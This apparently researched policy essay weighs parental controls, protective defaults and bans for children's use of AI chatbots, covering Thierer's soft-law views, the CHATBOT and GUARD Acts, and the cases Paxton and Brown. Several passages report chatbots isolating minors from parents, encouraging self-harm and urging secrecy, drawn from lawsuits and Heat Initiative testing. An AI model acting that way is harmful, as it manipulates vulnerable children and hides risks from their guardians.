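The phrase "less restrictive" comes from the test courts apply to restrictions on speech. The 2023 study uses it to describe a general preference about regulation, including regulation that may not restrict speech at all. Thierer is entitled to that preference, but he can't cite the courts' test as authority for it.

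In *My Latest Study on AI Governance* (2023), on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer wrote that audits and impact assessments could help companies build ethics into their products, provided they did not become bureaucratic and political. He had made a more pragmatic case for soft law on the same blog in August 2022. Congress had spent several sessions on driverless cars without passing a law, even though many members of both parties wanted one, so he advised even people who favoured strict AI regulation to have a "backup plan".

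The 2022 post cites a survey of 84 ethical frameworks for AI as evidence that such a plan already existed. The researchers found that the frameworks converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But a company could endorse all five principles and still release a product that harms children, so the agreement is weak evidence of how companies behave.

Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, urged Congress to preempt, or override, state rules on the most advanced AI models and to stop states from requiring audits and impact assessments to prevent discrimination. With nearly 50 AI bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York, he feared that one or two large states would set the rules for the whole country.

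Thierer discusses child safety in one passage of the testimony, which is the closest he comes to his television argument. He proposes that federal standards bodies help states agree on definitions for new child-safety rules. Where Congress lets states take the lead on such issues, he would encourage them to "first consider less-restrictive alternatives to regulation", such as AI training and education. He does not mention parental controls, filters or ratings, which take up most of his book on child protection.

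### What government may do

Thierer leaves government a considerable role. In the testimony and the essay with Ball and Lukianoff, he accepts:

- Enforcement of existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection when someone uses AI to cause harm.
- Federal oversight of the safety and security of the most advanced models, with more money and authority for the agencies responsible.
- New federal transparency requirements or narrow liability rules, if they pass a strict cost-benefit test.
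- State rules on AI in policing, schools and elections.

Some of these measures are mandates, since a transparency requirement puts a legal duty on a company just as the V-chip law did. Thierer therefore prefers light federal rules and punishing harm after it happens. This means the design of a particular rule matters more than the general argument about soft law, and he has been much less specific about chatbots.

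Thierer's clearest statement about AI chatbots is a short comment to Pluribus News, which appears in R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*. He predicted that 2026 would bring a "crazy-quilt" of conflicting state chatbot policies, which would limit competition, innovation and speech. He also expected free-speech challenges to the more onerous laws, and thought the courts would take years to resolve them. In the comment, he does not argue, as he did about television, that parents already have adequate tools.

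### The parental-choice case from others

Other policy analysts have made that argument about chatbots. In May 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objected that the GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would not let parents exempt their children from its ban. It quoted Jennifer Huddleston, who has written about soft law with Thierer, and Juan Londoño, both of the Cato Institute. They warned that a law this broad could keep young people from online tutors and language practice. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, describes a narrower ban, on AI companions for minors.

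The closest match to Thierer's television argument comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends parental controls rather than bans because families differ in their approach to technology and children differ in their needs. Thierer said much the same about the V-chip. ITIF also praises the CHATBOT Act, another Senate bill, for emphasising the role of parents, though it calls the bill flawed. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary (2026), the bill would fix a teenager's account at the most protective settings unless it was linked to a family account. Thierer argued against mandatory strict defaults in 2008, so ITIF's partial approval of the bill shouldn't be taken as his view.

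Ball, a co-author of Thierer's who joined him in attacking the discrimination bills, disagrees with him about what the law should require. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, Ball writes that a prudent law would make large AI companies verify or detect users' ages, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls.

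## The case for mandates on chatbots, and the replies

Supporters of new mandates on chatbots disagree about how much parents can do. Some want Congress to require parental controls, as it required the V-chip. Others think a child's safety shouldn't depend on a parent using parental controls, and want age limits or safer design. Some politicians support both approaches. Senator Ted Cruz voted for a ban on companion chatbots for minors days after introducing a bill on parental controls, the Miami Herald reported.

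### Requiring companies to build parental controls

Cruz introduced the *CHATBOT Act* in the U.S. Senate on April 28, 2026, with the Democrat Brian Schatz and two other senators. As introduced, it would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account". The parent could limit the child's time, turn off notifications, rewards and purchases, decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child tells it, and read a full record of the conversations.

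Before opening an account for a teenager aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and get consent. It would also have to offer the parent a family account. If the parent consented but declined the family account, the company would have to lock the teenager's settings at the most protective level. The bill would therefore require companies to get consent and set a default as well as offer a tool, while the V-chip law required only the tool.

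The controls also serve a different purpose from the V-chip. The bill as introduced lists no setting for topics, so it would guarantee that parents could shut off the chatbot at nine in the evening, but not that they could block conversations about sex. The committee's amended version would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from sharing obscene material with minors or materially assisting suicide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

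The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, has published a framework that gives parents more choice. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026) opens with a lawsuit brought by the mother of J.F., a Texas boy. His parents had banned social media at home and set Apple's controls to block any app rated above 12+. The App Store rated the companion service Character.AI 12+, so J.F. could download it at 15 without their knowledge. The suit alleges that the app's characters encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his parents.

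No court has fully tested those allegations, but the account of the app's rating is awkward for Thierer. J.F.'s parents had a house rule and a working filter, as he recommends, and the filter allowed the app because of its rating.

Burtell and Thayer want companies to link a minor's account to a parent by default. The parent could choose weekly summaries or immediate alerts and set the content filter. App stores would check users' ages and pass the information on, as a separate bill would require. Companies would also publish quarterly reports on the risks they found, their safeguards and how well those safeguards worked, including how often they missed something. Small developers would be exempt.

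The framework calls for alerts on words such as "anxiety" and "sex", which come up in ordinary homework. A parent who gets several false alarms a week may well turn the alerts off.

### Keeping minors off companion chatbots

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would leave parents no such choice. Under his substitute text:

- A company offering an "AI companion" would have to make every user open an account and prove they are an adult, for example with identification or a bank record. Typing in a birth date would not be enough.
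- The company would freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check, and would bar minors.
- Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human. It could not pose as a therapist, doctor or other licensed professional.
- Breaking the rules on companions, age checks or disclosure could cost up to $250,000 per violation. A separate criminal offence, with fines of the same size, would cover companies that knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide or violence.

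The best argument for a ban is that parental controls work poorly for companion chatbots. A parent can judge a film by its rating or by watching it once, but a companion chatbot talks privately with one child for months, and part of the risk is the attachment the child gradually forms. Even a parent with a full transcript would have to read hundreds of pages and notice that attachment early enough to act.

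Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, concluded in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. It also sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The bill would have regulated design, since a company could keep its young users by making its product safe enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues in a Brookings Institution brief that user tools leave too much to parents. People who share this view sometimes propose recalling dangerous chatbots, as is done with dangerous toys.

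Newsom's worry applies to the GUARD Act too. Its definition of a companion covers a chatbot that simulates an "emotional interaction" and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general-purpose chatbot that responds kindly to an unhappy teenager might qualify. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) calls the bill a ban that would keep children off chatbots entirely. Hawley denies this, and the definition covers only chatbots that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction, which a homework helper ordinarily wouldn't do. But a company facing $250,000 per violation would have good reason to exclude minors in doubtful cases.

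The Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, 2026, and the Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act without opposition in August. The House passed its own child-safety package in June, but it differed from Senate versions of some of the same measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In November senators were hoping to pass online-safety legislation as part of the annual defence bill. The measure already in the Senate's draft was separate from the chatbot bills and would let more victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. As of early December 2026, both chatbot bills appear to be waiting for a vote of the full Senate, and they will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before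 its term ends in January.

States are also trying both approaches. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and its categories include bans on minors' access, parental tools and family accounts.

### Whether families use the controls

Parents appear to use parental controls on social media even less than they used the V-chip. Kaiser found in 2004 that 15% of parents had ever used the V-chip. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told senators in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. About 200,000 parents used its parental controls, covering about 400,000 teenagers, or 2% of those users. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

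Comparable figures for chatbots are hard to find, partly because the controls are new. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI came under pressure to add them after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. Its controls, introduced in September 2025, require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours of use and turn off features such as memory and image generation, and may receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The parent can't read the conversations. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

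Thierer said many families left the V-chip unused because they relied on house rules instead. Families may also rely on house rules for chatbots, but parents can't make rules about a product without knowing that their child uses it. In a Pew Research Center survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenagers did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Pew interviewed teenagers and their own parents, so at least a fifth of the teenage users had a parent who didn't know they used chatbots.

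Much of that use is probably harmless. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that more than half of teenagers had used chatbots to find information or do schoolwork. Sixteen per cent had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Parents who set no controls on a chatbot used for homework may be making a reasonable decision. But 12% of American teenagers is more than two million people, and their parents may not have set up controls.

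Higher take-up might not solve the problem either. A 2023 research review by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone, *Do Parental Control Tools Fulfil Family Expectations for Child Protection?*, found mixed results. Some studies found that controls reduced children's exposure to risk. Others found no effect, or found drawbacks such as family conflict and lost opportunities online. Most of the studies predate chatbots, and families who install controls may differ from families who don't, so the review can't show how well a family account would work. But its findings are a reason not to assume that a legal duty to offer controls would protect children by itself. They also give some support to Thierer's later preference for tools that start a conversation between parent and child.

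### Rating a conversation

Nobody can label a chatbot's replies in advance the way a network labels a TV episode, and it doesn't help much for parents to try the chatbot first. Burtell and Thayer point out that a parent may have an ordinary conversation with it while the child has a very different experience.

But software can also classify a conversation as it happens, which no television could do. A second model, or the chatbot itself, estimates whether each message and draft reply falls into a forbidden category. The system can then refuse, change the subject, show a helpline or alert someone. Burtell and Thayer imagine a parent typing that a child should have no conversations above a PG-13 level. Unlike V-chip owners, the parent wouldn't need to learn what labels like D or FV mean.

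Adam Raine's parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never stopped a conversation and nobody alerted them. If that is right, the system detected the risk and no useful action followed. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to act on such warnings, whether or not a parent has set up any controls.

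Some harmful conversations would also pass any filter based on film ratings. When J.F. complained that his mother had forgotten to buy a pencil sharpener, a Character.AI chatbot suggested that this would fit his parents' "pattern of ignoring and neglect". The remark contains no sex, violence or swearing. It becomes alarming when it is one of many such remarks, so a filter would have to assess the conversations as a whole. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

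Testers can still rate the product, even if nobody can rate each reply in advance. Researchers working with the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, spent 50 hours on Character.AI using child accounts. They found that characters routinely told children to keep the relationship secret from their parents. Such tests resemble the spot checks that the FCC's Media Bureau wanted for television, but someone would have to repeat them whenever a company changed its model.

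### Who should set the default

Instagram has used both controls that parents must switch on and protections that apply automatically. Since 2024 Meta has placed teenagers in accounts that restrict contact and content, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept them. When families had to opt in to parental supervision, fewer than 10% of teenagers had it. Meta's 97% figure doesn't show that the restrictions protected anyone, and it leaves out children who lied about their age. Still, the comparison suggests that a default reaches far more children than an optional tool.

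Companies sometimes choose such defaults on their own, which Thierer accepts. Roblox, the gaming platform, told Mollenkamp that it checks ages for chat and gives users under 16 accounts with "protective defaults". It was responding to a Senate hearing about the sexual exploitation of children on Roblox, so it made these choices under some political pressure.

A default for minors avoids several of the problems Thierer predicted in 2008. Adults wouldn't find their chatbot locked and call a helpline, provided the company knows they are adults, which is difficult to determine. The CHATBOT Act states that it doesn't require companies to verify ages, but a company would be responsible if a user's youth was "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* calls this standard vague and predicts that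 it will encourage companies to collect more data.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also predicts that companies afraid of liability would ask for identification or estimate ages from facial scans, which would sometimes get ages wrong. EFF also objects that the bill prescribes one way for every family to supervise children, with the same monitoring system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. It compares the consent rule to requiring a parent's permission before a 17-year-old borrows a library book.

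EFF's most serious objection is that a full archive of what a teenager has told a chatbot would attract hackers and could be misused in a family dispute. Chatbot companies already store many conversations, so part of that danger exists without the bill. The bill adds a second person with access, and tools for analysing the record "at scale". For a teenager asking how to get help with an abusive parent, that could be worse than having no controls.

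The bill contains a partial answer. A parent of a teenager can consent without opening a family account, and the bill then gives the parent no right to the transcripts. The locked defaults would still apply. A sensible amendment would keep those defaults and let older teenagers have conversations that a parent can't read, with alerts only in emergencies.

Congress would also have to define "most protective." For notifications and badges, it means off. For time limits, the most protective setting is arguably zero minutes, and the bill as introduced doesn't give a number. A default that made the chatbot nearly useless would bring back Thierer's objection, since teenagers would have a strong reason to claim to be adults.

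### Age checks after Paxton

The Supreme Court decisions on cable and internet filters favoured user tools because they applied strict scrutiny. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Court used a less demanding test and upheld a Texas age-check law by six votes to three. The law required a website to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors.

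Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to enforce that limit, as shops do with alcohol. He reasoned that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid showing their age first, so the law burdens their speech only incidentally. It therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Under that test, Texas did not have to prove that filters would work less well. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to lawful speech based on its content.

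Supporters of age limits for chatbots can cite *Paxton* to argue that age checks are not suspect in themselves. The dispute is over what the checks restrict. Most conversations with a companion chatbot aren't obscene, even for minors. A teenager may be discussing loneliness or acting out a story about dragons, and *Brown*, the video-game case, held that minors have free-speech rights of their own. On this reading, *Paxton* helps the GUARD Act's provisions on sexual content but does little for its ban on companions. The bill's drafters seem to have expected strict scrutiny, because their findings cite a "compelling governmental interest", a phrase Congress also used in the V-chip law.

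They could also argue that a companion chatbot is a product and that a ban on selling it to children doesn't regulate speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling doesn't bind other courts and left the question open.

The CHATBOT Act is also vulnerable under *Brown*, where Justice Scalia wrote that laws requiring parental consent before children can receive speech "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". The duties to offer controls and turn off badges are easier to defend, since they burden little speech. If Congress passed both bills, a company challenging the GUARD Act's ban could argue that family accounts are a less restrictive alternative, as Playboy did with the free blocking that Congress had required in the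 same Act as the rule it was challenging.

### A 14-year-old whose parent has set up nothing

Suppose a 14-year-old girl starts talking to a chatbot at night because she is lonely. Her mother has set up no controls and doesn't know about the conversations.

The mother hasn't linked an account, so under voluntary controls like OpenAI's she can't apply settings and gets no alerts. The girl has whatever protection the company gives users it believes are under 18, and another service might give her none.

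A law that only required every company to offer controls would change little for her. Every service would have the tool, perhaps with clearer menus, but it would go unused, like most V-chips.

With a protective default, she could open an account and it would already be set for a teenager, with no late-night notifications and no badges for coming back. If the default included content rules, the chatbot would also refuse sexual roleplay. She could still spend hours confiding in it. The CHATBOT Act would be stricter, because a company that knew her age would need her mother's consent before she could open an account. If her mother ignored the request, the girl would get no account, so the bill would work as a ban for children of the most passive parents. If her mother agreed without reading further, the locked settings would apply and nobody would see the transcripts. The consent rule covers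 creating accounts, so it might not apply to a chatbot the girl could use without one.

Under the GUARD Act, a companion service would have to turn her away even if her mother wanted her to use it. She could probably still use a general-purpose chatbot for homework. But if she began telling it about her loneliness, its maker would have to decide whether it had become a companion under the bill. A cautious company might block her, which would remove the risk but also a possible source of good advice.

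If she claims to be 19, the voluntary controls, the required controls and the default would not apply to her unless the company noticed from her conversations that she was younger. The GUARD Act's age check would keep her from passing as 19, but she could still use her mother's verified account, where the chatbot would treat her as an adult.
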